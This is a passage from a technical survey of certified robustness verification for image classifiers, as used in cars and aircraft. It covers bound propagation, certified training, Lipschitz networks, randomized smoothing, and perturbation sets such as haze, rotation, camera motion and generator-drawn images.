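Some verifiers split the input ranges rather than the ReLUs. In a toy network from Durand, splitting one input's range in two narrows the computed output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and narrowing the range of one usually has almost no effect on the output range.

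Verification can also save time by running a fast verifier first and a slower one only on the inputs that the first fails to certify. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cascading Robustness Verification* on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Semidefinite programming, the slower method, certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes on its own. Running a faster linear method first raised the share to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The share rose because the slower method often failed to finish its calculation, even on inputs that the faster one could certify.

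Attacks put an upper limit on the share of inputs that any verifier could certify. In the MNIST example this limit was 48%, so a better verifier might still certify the 12% of inputs that remained undecided. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both a network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, since no attack succeeds on an input with a valid certificate.

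### Exact solvers and exponential cost

Reluplex, introduced in 2017 and succeeded by Marabou, describes the network as linear constraints plus one ReLU constraint per neuron, then searches for an input that satisfies them all and breaks the desired property. If no such input exists, the property holds. The search extends the simplex method, a classical procedure for linear constraints, with steps that repair violated ReLU constraints. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs are not enough.

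Mixed-integer programming uses general-purpose optimisation software instead. For every unstable ReLU it adds a variable d that must be either 0 or 1. For an output y = ReLU(z) with z in [−0.1, 0.1], the constraints are

```
y ≥ 0        y ≥ z        y ≤ 0.1d        y ≤ z + 0.1(1 − d)
```

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. The software first solves an easier problem in which d can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2y ≤ z + 0.1, or y ≤ 0.5z + 0.05, which is the upper line from the first example. If this relaxed problem is inconclusive, the software fixes d at 0 and at 1 in turn, so it also uses branch and bound.

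All these methods can take exponential time. Each unstable ReLU can be in two states, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. With 40 unstable ReLUs there are up to about 1.1 trillion, and a solver that checks a thousand per second would take about 35 years to check them all. Solvers normally avoid most of this work because a single bound can rule out a large group of combinations. But because the problem is NP-hard, no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

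Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared several tools in *NNV*, the paper that introduced their own verifier. They tested the tools on 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The table shows the results for one safety property, which holds for 42 of the networks and fails for three.

| Method | Networks decided | Total time |
|---|---|---|
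| Reluplex | 45 | 7.9 hours |
| Marabou | 45 | 5.4 hours |
| NNV, exact | 45 | 23 minutes |
| ReluVal | 45 | 7 minutes |
| NNV, approximate | 29 | 52 seconds |
| Zonotopes (a fast approximation) | 2 | 3 seconds |

ReluVal was the fastest of the tools that decided every case. It combines linear bounds with input splitting, which suits networks with only five inputs. These are old versions of the tools, and camera networks are far larger, so the times are a poor guide to what is possible on a road image today. The comparison still shows that running times can differ widely between methods that give exact answers.

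### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verification often fails because the network was not trained to be easy to verify. Certified training addresses this by using the verifier's bounds during training.

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Adversarial training first runs an attack on each example and then lowers the loss on the altered version. This usually makes the network harder to attack, but it underestimates the danger when the attack misses the worst input. Certified training calculates the loss from lower bounds on the margins, so it overestimates the danger instead. As Durand writes, the true worst-case loss always lies between the two:

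```
loss under attack  ≤  true worst-case loss  ≤  loss from the bounds
```

Most current methods compute the bounds with IBP because it is fast and in practice produces better networks than tighter methods do, even though its bounds are the loosest. A common explanation is that tighter bounds change more abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes them difficult to improve step by step during training. Training usually begins with ordinary images and then gradually enlarges the perturbation set. In the original version, this took hundreds of passes through the data.

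Training with loose bounds lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and later methods are designed to reduce this effect. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound. SABR uses an attack to find an adversarial input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it. Its training bounds are not sound because they cover only part of the input set, but this doesn't affect the final guarantee, which a separate verifier computes on the trained network. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss from the bounds.

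Durand collects published results for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks commonly classify more than 90% of test images correctly. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Training method | Every pixel value ±2 steps out of 255 | Every pixel value ±8 steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1% / 56.2% | 48.9% / 35.0% |
| SABR | 79.9% / 63.3% | 52.4% / 35.1% |
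| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 53.4% / 35.4% |

The newer methods improve both figures considerably for the smaller perturbation. For the larger one, even the best network in the table misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images, which is too many for use in a car. Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because large changes can make the classes hard to tell apart. Loose bounds add to it, because training then penalises the network for failures that cannot happen.

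Published comparisons between these methods are also less reliable than they look. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* instead searched for the full range of settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. It often found better settings than the original papers had used. After this tuning, recent progress looked much smaller than claimed, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, while MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results. A car developer choosing between them would have to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for certified accuracy.

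### How much depends on the random seed

Training also depends on a random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The researchers then gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes for each of 100 test images. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The highest and lowest certified rates differed by about 83 points.

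The spread is largest at intermediate perturbation sizes, because nearly all networks pass when the changes are tiny and fail when they are large. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

The study compared these figures with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between about 2 and 10 points. This is a serious criticism, but the comparison is not quite fair because the ten networks had ordinary training, whereas several of the 11 papers used training designed for robustness. Certified training works directly on the bounds, which might make the results more consistent, but the study did not test this. The study also counted an image as a failure if the verifier ran out of time, so some of the spread may come from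 networks that were harder to verify but not less robust.

Even with the Mars figures, small improvements would be hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 11.8 points and ten seeds per method, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so a claimed gain of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so variation between seeds does not invalidate it. If a manufacturer retrains the network for a software update, the old certificates no longer apply, and the new network may have far fewer at the same accuracy.

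Engineers can reasonably train ten networks from different random seeds and keep the best, if they then measure its certified accuracy on images that played no part in the choice. This check matters because a seed that does well on some images may do worse on new ones. The study split its test images into two halves of 50 and compared each network's results on both. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the best networks on one half were also the best on the other. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31, though with so few images some of this may be noise.

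### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to design the network so that its output cannot change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than K·t. Consider a network with one output f(x) that answers "red light" if f(x) is positive and "green light" if it is negative. The answer cannot change until f reaches zero, so it is certainly the same for all inputs closer than

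```
radius = |f(x)| / K
```

If f(x) = 0.5 and K = 1, the radius is 0.5. Computing it requires no search or solver, because a single run of the network gives f(x) and K is known in advance. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest over all comparisons between classes.

The distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. In the earlier examples, every value could instead change independently by up to ε.

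A good K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid one, but it is often far too large. Ten layers that can each at most double a distance give K = 1,024, even if no input causes all ten to do so. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network.

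Until recently, such networks were small and not very accurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their training procedure moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which avoids much of the computation earlier methods needed. They also replaced convolution, the sliding filter most image networks use to compare neighbouring pixels. They proved that, under certain conditions, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal values by one position and combines them with orthogonal matrices.

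On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier design, at that radius. The improvement was smaller at the 36/255 radius, where BRONet, an earlier network less than a twentieth of the size but trained with additional synthetic images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy.

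These figures are still far below the ordinary accuracy of modern image classifiers, which exceeds 80% on ImageNet. Results are better on simpler tasks such as CIFAR-10, where a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained with synthetic images, reached 92.7% ordinary and 81.7% certified accuracy at the smaller radius.

Because the radius takes almost no computation, a car could calculate one for every camera image as it drives. These images have no labels, so the radius would guarantee only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

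### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's layers. It builds a new classifier around an ordinary one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each value in the image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

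Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

```
R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable has a 99% chance of falling below 2.33.

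The formula comes from the case where the boundaries of the two classes are flat and parallel. Moving the image a distance t in the most harmful direction brings it t/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary of its own class. The probability of the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ), while that of its rival rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ). These probabilities are equal when t = R. Cohen and colleagues showed that flat boundaries are the worst case, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

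With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is

```
R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58
```

A change of length 0.58 is small when spread evenly over an image. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it moves each value by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015. This is about 0.4 of a grey level, which is one step on the usual scale of 255. Brightening the entire image by one grey level is a change of length about 1.52, so the certificate does not cover it.

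Changes can be much larger if they are concentrated in a small part of the image. The same length of 0.58 allows a change of 8.5 grey levels throughout a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or nearly 150 levels in one value of one pixel. The guarantee is therefore more useful against small local disturbances than against changes in lighting. LipNeXt's radius of 36/255, spread evenly over an image of this size, allows a change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value.

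The probabilities come from random samples, so the guarantee is statistical. If the base classifier returns the same class on all 688 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, so pB is at most 0.01. The certified radius grows slowly with more samples. For σ = 0.25, it rises from 0.58 with 688 copies to about 0.95 with 100,000 copies that all agree.

More noise can also increase the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. A standard deviation of 0.25 corresponds to about 64 grey levels, so the noisy copies look very grainy. Developers normally train the base classifier on such images, and its accuracy falls. If pA drops too far, adding noise no longer increases the radius.

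The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so a car that runs the base classifier once per image to save time does not have it. With 100 votes per image and ten images per second, the car's computer would have to run the network 1,000 times per second. Computing a certificate for each image would take many more runs.

### What each method guarantees and costs

The methods differ in the kind of guarantee they give and in when the computation happens. Engineers run the heavy calculations for bound propagation and exact solvers before release, whereas randomized smoothing adds computation every time the system processes an image.

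| Method | Guarantee | Network it applies to | Cost of a certificate | Cost of an answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Deterministic, but often inconclusive | Mainly networks trained with these bounds | About one extra run | One run |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | Deterministic, tighter, still sometimes inconclusive | Existing networks, if they are not too large | Often seconds to minutes | One run |
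| Branch and bound, including β-CROWN, and exact solvers | Deterministic, with a definite answer if there is enough time | Small networks, or larger ones trained to be easy to verify | Seconds to hours, exponential in the worst case | One run |
| Lipschitz bounds | Deterministic, within a Euclidean radius | Networks designed for the purpose | One run | One run |
| Randomized smoothing | Statistical, within a Euclidean radius | A voting classifier built around almost any network | Hundreds to 100,000 runs | Often 100 runs or more |

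Certified training produces networks on which the first three methods succeed more often, but it proves nothing by itself, so it is not in the table.

Bound propagation and branch and bound leave the network unchanged, which is a great advantage if it is already in a car. They also allow the widest choice of perturbation sets, since a verifier can use any set it can describe with suitable ranges or constraints. Their main limitation is the size of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks, but a manufacturer would have to replace the network's single answer with a vote and then check the new system's accuracy and response time.

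A steering network returns a number, so these methods need some adaptation. Bound propagation is the simplest choice because it directly computes upper and lower limits on the steering angle. A Lipschitz constant also works. If K = 2 degrees per unit of distance, an input change of length 0.14 can alter the angle by at most 0.28 degrees. The smoothing formula above does not apply to an angle because it relies on votes between classes. Variants of smoothing can bound the average or median angle over many noisy images, but the car would then have to steer by that average or median.

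## Which changes to an image a guarantee should cover

An engineer must choose the perturbation set before starting a proof. The set should have good coverage, meaning that it contains the changes the camera will meet on the road, and it should be realistic, meaning that it excludes images no camera could form. If coverage is poor, the certificate may be correct but irrelevant. If the set is unrealistic, a certificate still holds for the realistic images, because a proof over a set also applies to every subset. However, the proof becomes harder to find, and a single impossible image can be a counterexample to a property that holds for every image a camera could form.

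### Pixel balls

The most common perturbation set is the pixel ball, in which each pixel value can change independently by up to ε. It covers every combination of these changes and requires no model of weather or optics, which makes it a sensible choice against an attacker who can slightly alter a digital image.

A ball around an image cannot usefully cover larger changes, such as the change from day to night. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that part of a stop sign has the value 0.6 by day and 0.1 at night. A ball around the daytime image contains the night image only if ε is at least 0.5. But every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a ball of this size around any photograph contains the same plain grey rectangle. The network gives that rectangle a single answer, so no amount of training can make it robust around both a stop sign and a speed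 limit sign while still telling them apart.

The conflict often starts at smaller values of ε. If two photographs of different signs differ by at most 0.4 in every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both once ε reaches 0.2. The certified training results described earlier used changes of 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.008 and 0.03.

Pixel balls also cover movement poorly. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by a tenth of a pixel, the values along the edge change by 0.1. Nobody would notice the shift, but the shifted image lies outside a ball of radius 8/255.

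### Haze, contrast and blur

A parametric set describes the change with a formula that has one or a few adjustable numbers. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, used this formula for haze:

```
new value = (1 − h) · old value + h · haze colour
```

The haze level h runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). With white haze at h = 0.5, a dark pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a bright one from 0.9 to 0.95, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35. A pixel ball would need ε = 0.4 to include this image. The haze set includes it but none of the meaningless images, because all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image depend on the single number h.

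For a fixed photograph, the new values are linear in h. Paterson and colleagues could therefore add h as a variable in the verifier Marabou and check every haze level from zero to a chosen maximum. They also wrote formulas for contrast, which makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker, and for blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They tested individual levels of both but reported no proofs for either. Neither formula is linear in its level, so both are harder to encode in Marabou.

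The main case study compared six networks on seven classes of German speed limit signs, and accuracy on clear images did not show which networks would do best in haze or under changed contrast. The most accurate network on clear images, at 98.8%, fell behind a slightly less accurate one when the haze level exceeded about 0.7. The second network was also better under changed contrast. Among the four simplest networks, the most accurate one on clear images deteriorated rapidly even in light haze.

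The formal proofs covered only the two smallest networks and 30 images of one sign. For each image, Paterson and colleagues computed the smallest pixel change and the lowest haze level that caused an error. On one image, network 1B tolerated a larger pixel change than network 1A (0.006 against 0.002), but 1A tolerated more haze (0.623 against 0.525). On another image, both networks failed at a pixel change of 0.002, yet 1A tolerated twice as much haze. Robustness to pixel changes was therefore a poor predictor of robustness to haze, at least for these two networks.

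In all 30 cases, the proof gave the same haze threshold as a simple search that tested individual levels. But the proof also ruled out errors between the tested levels, which the search could not do.

The haze formula applies the same haze to every pixel, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. This simplification is reasonable for a cropped picture of a sign, which is all at roughly the same distance, but not for a picture of a whole street. At h = 1 the image is a plain colour, and both of the most accurate networks assigned it to the same speed limit. That class therefore appeared almost immune to haze, even though the sign was no longer visible in the image.

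### An aircraft classifier at Airbus

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied similar sets to an industrial prototype that Airbus did not intend for real use. Airbus had collected video from 400 flights over two years. The researchers cut out greyscale images from the taxiing footage, each centred on an object, and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.

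The researchers verified the correctly classified images against noise, for which they used a pixel ball, and against these two changes:

```
brightness:   new value = old value + b            with b between −β and β
contrast:     new value = μ + c · (old value − μ)  with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ
```

Here μ is a fixed mean brightness of 0.2585. They built the brightness formula into an extra layer in front of the network so that an ordinary verifier could handle it. This layer also let them combine brightness with noise. They had no immediate way to combine contrast with noise, because the contrast formula would then multiply two unknowns and the verifier accepts only linear operations.

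Five noise levels and six brightness levels gave 30 combinations per image. The researchers didn't have to run the verifier on every combination, because a proof for one range also covers every smaller range, and a counterexample in one range also lies in every larger range. They ran the verifier 13,231 times and inferred the other 59% of the answers. Even so, 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit per image.

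Elboher and colleagues found the network much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They considered this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. However, this ranking follows partly from how the changes are defined. A pixel ball of size 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1, so the network can never be more robust to this kind of noise than to brightness. Real sensor noise is also mostly random, so it is very unlikely to form the worst pattern in the ball.

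The brightness set includes impossible images and omits the overexposed ones that a camera would produce. With b = 0.5, for example, a pixel of value 0.8 rises to 1.3, which is brighter than white. A real camera would record it as 1 and lose detail in the bright areas. DeepCert's contrast formula avoids this problem by limiting all values to between 0 and 1.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotation moves the contents of an image instead of changing their brightness. Each pixel of the rotated image corresponds to a point in the original that usually falls between four pixels, so its value is a blend of theirs. As the angle θ grows, this point moves across the original and the pixel's value follows an irregular curve. Verifiers such as CROWN need straight lines that stay below and above this curve.

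DeepG, a method from 2019, finds a lower line in three steps, and an upper line in the same way:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some sample angles, and place a line as close as possible below these values.
2. Find a Lipschitz constant K for the gap between the curve and the line, which limits how fast the gap can change.
3. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, and measure the gap in the middle of each. Inside an interval of width w, the gap can be smaller than the measured value by at most K·w/2. If it could be negative, lower the line by that amount.

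For example, suppose K is 0.5 per degree, the intervals are 0.2 degrees wide and the smallest measured gap is 0.01. The true gap could be as low as 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.04, so the line has to move down by 0.04. With intervals 0.02 degrees wide and the same smallest measured gap, the true gap is at least 0.005, so the line can stay where it is.

DeepG refines its intervals one after another, which is slow. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces this refinement with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels and intervals at once. The resulting tool, Super-DeepG, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, certified 98 of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. Part of the difference comes from the hardware,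 since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 photographs for rotations of up to 10 degrees. The network misclassified 26 of the other 35 even without rotation, so only nine of the failures can be due to rotation or loose bounds. For a small range of scaling, Super-DeepG certified 75 of the 79 images that the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it certified only 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network without special training for rotation.

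Much of the precision comes from splitting the range of angles. When Cohen and colleagues divided the 60-degree range for MNIST into 6-degree pieces, they certified 86% of the images. With 1-degree pieces, they certified 98%, because a shorter stretch of the curve is closer to a straight line. Splitting works well here because the angle is the only number that can vary.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used several connected line segments for each limit, which follow the curve more closely. This method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, it certified 91% of the images, five percentage points more than Super-DeepG, but took 28 seconds per image instead of about one.

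A different approach searches directly for the worst transformation instead of working with the pixel curves. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes GeoRobust, which treats the network as a black box and can search over combinations of transformations. Its developers ran it on large ImageNet classifiers.

Rotation realistically models a camera tilting sideways, and scaling roughly models the approach to a sign that faces the camera. No combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting can reproduce perspective, which makes the far edge of a sign look shorter than the near edge when a car passes the sign at an angle.

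### Camera motion

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method of Batten and colleagues to perspective. The researchers work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking:

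```
H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹
```

In this formula, K is a matrix that describes the camera, R is the camera's rotation, t is its displacement, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the distance to the surface. Because t is divided by d, moving the camera sideways shifts a nearby sign more than a distant one. If the camera only turns, t is zero, so n and d drop out and the formula works for scenes of any shape.

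To build the new image, the program works backwards and finds the point in the original image that supplies each new pixel (u, v). If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a movement called yaw, this point is

```
u₀ = x_c + f · (f·sin ψ + (u − x_c)·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ)
v₀ = y_c + f · (v − y_c) / (f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ)
```

where f is the focal length in pixels and (x_c, y_c) is the centre of the image. Take f = 100, a centre at (50, 50) and a turn of 5 degrees. The new pixel at (50, 50) then takes its value from about (58.75, 50), which is a blend of one quarter of pixel 58 and three quarters of pixel 59 in that row. The new pixel at (80, 70) takes its value from about (89.8, 70.6). The two points have moved by different amounts and in slightly different directions, which produces the perspective effect.

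The Lipschitz constant depends on how fast the source point moves. For the central pixel in this example, it moves by at most 1.76 pixels per degree. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.5, the new pixel's value can change by at most 0.88 per degree. With samples every 0.01 degrees, no angle is more than 0.005 degrees from a sample, so the value can differ from its value at the nearest sample by at most 0.0044. The program adds the slope of the bounding line to the Lipschitz constant and then shifts the line in the same way as DeepG.

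The formulas include a division that fails if the denominator is zero. For the images in the study, this happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the verified ranges.

Durand and colleagues verified networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. They varied one camera movement at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases they proved robust.

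| Camera movement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The networks did best on roll and sideways movement, which under the study's assumptions are a plain rotation and a shear. The zeros for traffic signs do not show that every sign fails, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases. It also searched all images within the computed bounds, including some that no camera movement would produce, so a counterexample there may not correspond to a real view. Earlier studies had found these sign networks brittle under simple pixel changes, so the result is stronger evidence against these networks than against sign recognition in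 general.

On MNIST, the certified share fell as the allowed movement grew, from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. The researchers also tested a classifier for pilots that detects whether a runway is visible. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The researchers certified 16% of its test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and only 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

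This set covers the movement of a car better than the sets for flat rotation do, but it has two weaknesses. It omits parallax, the way near objects shift in front of distant ones, so it cannot represent sideways movement in a street full of parked cars. Turning the camera also brings new parts of the scene into view, which the program has to fill in with made-up pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, filling the gap with black gave a certified share of 34% and mirroring the edge of the image gave 42%, so some failures came from the artificial border.

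Hanjiang Hu and colleagues avoided the restriction to flat surfaces by using a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene. In 2022 they introduced MetaRoom, an indoor dataset with a dense point cloud of the whole room. They applied randomized smoothing to camera positions, taking a vote of the classifier's predictions on images from many slightly different viewpoints. A later version, pixel-wise smoothing, adds the noise to the image instead, so it needs fewer new viewpoints. These methods can represent objects at different depths, but their guarantees are statistical. A car would also need an accurate point cloud of each street, and moving traffic is much harder to map than furniture in a room.

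### Sets drawn by a generative model

Some changes to an image have no convenient formula. For example, a bend in the road can look different in many ways and still require the same steering. One solution is to train a generative model, a network that generates images from a short list of numbers, and use the range of those numbers as the perturbation set.

Parameshwaran and Wang call their version SEVIN. They trained one network to compress each simulated road image into a code of eight numbers and a second one, the decoder, to redraw the image from the code. They then took the codes of images that require similar steering and enclosed them in a region with flat sides. Finally, they joined the decoder to the steering network and used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that every code in the region leads to acceptable steering. The original images have 5,120 values each, so the verifier searched a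 space with 640 times fewer dimensions.

The verifier proved all five properties for both steering networks on clear images, in under a second each. The researchers then trained new generators that could also vary brightness or motion blur. The larger network, ResNet18, kept all five properties when brightness varied by up to 40%. At 50%, the verifier no longer confirmed two of them, including the basic requirement never to steer left in a right turn. The smaller network lost one property at only 20%, though that property concerned the size of the steering command, not its direction.

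The 2023 verification competition included a related problem. A generator draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance across a range of distances and a range of the random inputs that vary the rest of the scene. Nobody has to label the images, because the correct distance is one of the generator's inputs.

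The main objection is that the proof covers only images the generator can produce. SEVIN's images come from one simulated track, and the researchers processed them to keep little besides the lane markings. If the generator never produces an image of a pedestrian, a proof over all its images does not cover pedestrians. Parameshwaran and Wang also assume that the steering network responds almost identically to an original image and its redrawn version. They aim for a difference of about 1%, which they can measure on sample images but have not proved for all images.

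The region of codes raises a similar problem. The researchers built it from samples and assumed that every point between them corresponds to a road image with similar steering. But a point halfway between the codes for two sharp left turns might produce a blurred road with no clear direction. In the competition problem, the generator might draw a vehicle at 22 metres when 20 was requested. A distance estimator that correctly reported 22 would then appear to be wrong, while one that mistakenly reported 20 would pass.

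Every perturbation set is a simplified model, including those defined by the haze formula and those produced by a generator. An engineer can read the haze formula and see that it ignores distance, but a generator's omissions are hidden in its weights. Generators are still useful for finding failures, because an engineer can look at the resulting image and judge whether it is plausible. Proofs based on generated sets deserve less trust until somebody has compared the generated images with a large number of real ones.

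### Counterexamples that experts reject

Even a small pixel ball can contain images whose correct label is debatable. A handwritten 1 may resemble a 7 after slight changes, and a network that labels it a 7 is not clearly wrong. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often verifiers report such cases as violations.

They collected counterexamples from α,β-CROWN for three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. Human experts could not label thousands of images, so the researchers used a group of other classifiers instead. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if roughly 30% of these classifiers agreed with the network's supposedly wrong answer. They reported false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first network and setting in each of their tables. Over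 all the networks, their counts give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

The researchers also checked the first network in each group by hand and found many debatable images that the substitute experts had missed. This raised the false positives to 79 of 695 (11.4%) on MNIST and 35 of 615 (5.7%) on CIFAR-10. The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its counts.

Afzal and colleagues then accepted any answer that was reasonable for the original image according to the group of classifiers. On the first MNIST network, this increased the number of proofs only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. They conclude that the usual definition of robustness can be too strict. In their figures, roughly nine in ten counterexamples were real errors, so debatable labels explain only a small part of the failures.

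The study did not test whether a camera could have produced the images. If a network misreads a digit covered in an artificial noise pattern, that counts as a real error as long as people can still read the digit. The study also included no driving images. The same ambiguity could affect small or distant speed limit signs, where a few changed pixels may make a 3 look like an 8, but how often this happens would have to be measured separately.

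### Stickers, dirt and rain

A printed sticker can show almost any pattern but covers only a small part of a sign. The natural perturbation set therefore lets the pixels in one patch take any value and keeps all the others fixed. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions, and a verifier can check each as a separate problem.

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by running a classifier on many copies of the image, each with a different area masked. The masks are chosen so that at least one covers the sticker wherever it is. If the classifier is correct for every pair of masks, the procedure is certain to resist any single patch up to the chosen size. On ImageNet, the researchers reported 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The guarantee does not automatically extend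 to several separate stickers, such as those in the 2018 stop sign experiment.

The same set can represent a leaf or a thin post in front of a sign. But if an obstacle hides most of the sign, the image may not contain enough information to identify the sign correctly, and the car then has to rely on earlier images or a map.

Dirt on the lens is harder to describe. Paterson and colleagues mention grease and water droplets as causes of blur, but their formula blurs the whole image equally, while a droplet distorts only the area behind it. For a thin film of dirt, an engineer could apply the haze formula to one region and let the haze density vary. The formula would remain linear and easy to verify, but it would not reproduce how a droplet bends light.

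Rain combines several effects, including streaks in the air, drops on the windscreen and reflections from the wet road. Durand and colleagues list snow and lens flare among the more complex changes that neither norm balls around the pixel values nor camera motion can represent. When no formula describes such a change, engineers can model it with a generator or verify blends between simulated images of clear and bad weather.

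### Several changes at once

The sets differ in how many numbers can vary, which largely determines how difficult the proof is.

| Perturbation set | Numbers that vary | What it covers well | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | One for every pixel value | Tiny changes of any kind | Night, fog and movement |
| Brightness, contrast or haze | One each | Uniform changes in light or visibility | Shadows, glare and fog that thickens with distance |
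| Flat rotation, scaling or shift | One or two | Sideways tilt and small shifts | Perspective |
| Camera motion over a flat surface | Up to six | Signs and road markings from different viewpoints | Depth, and objects that hide one another |
| Generative model | Eight in SEVIN | Varied scenes that resemble the training images | Anything the model cannot draw |
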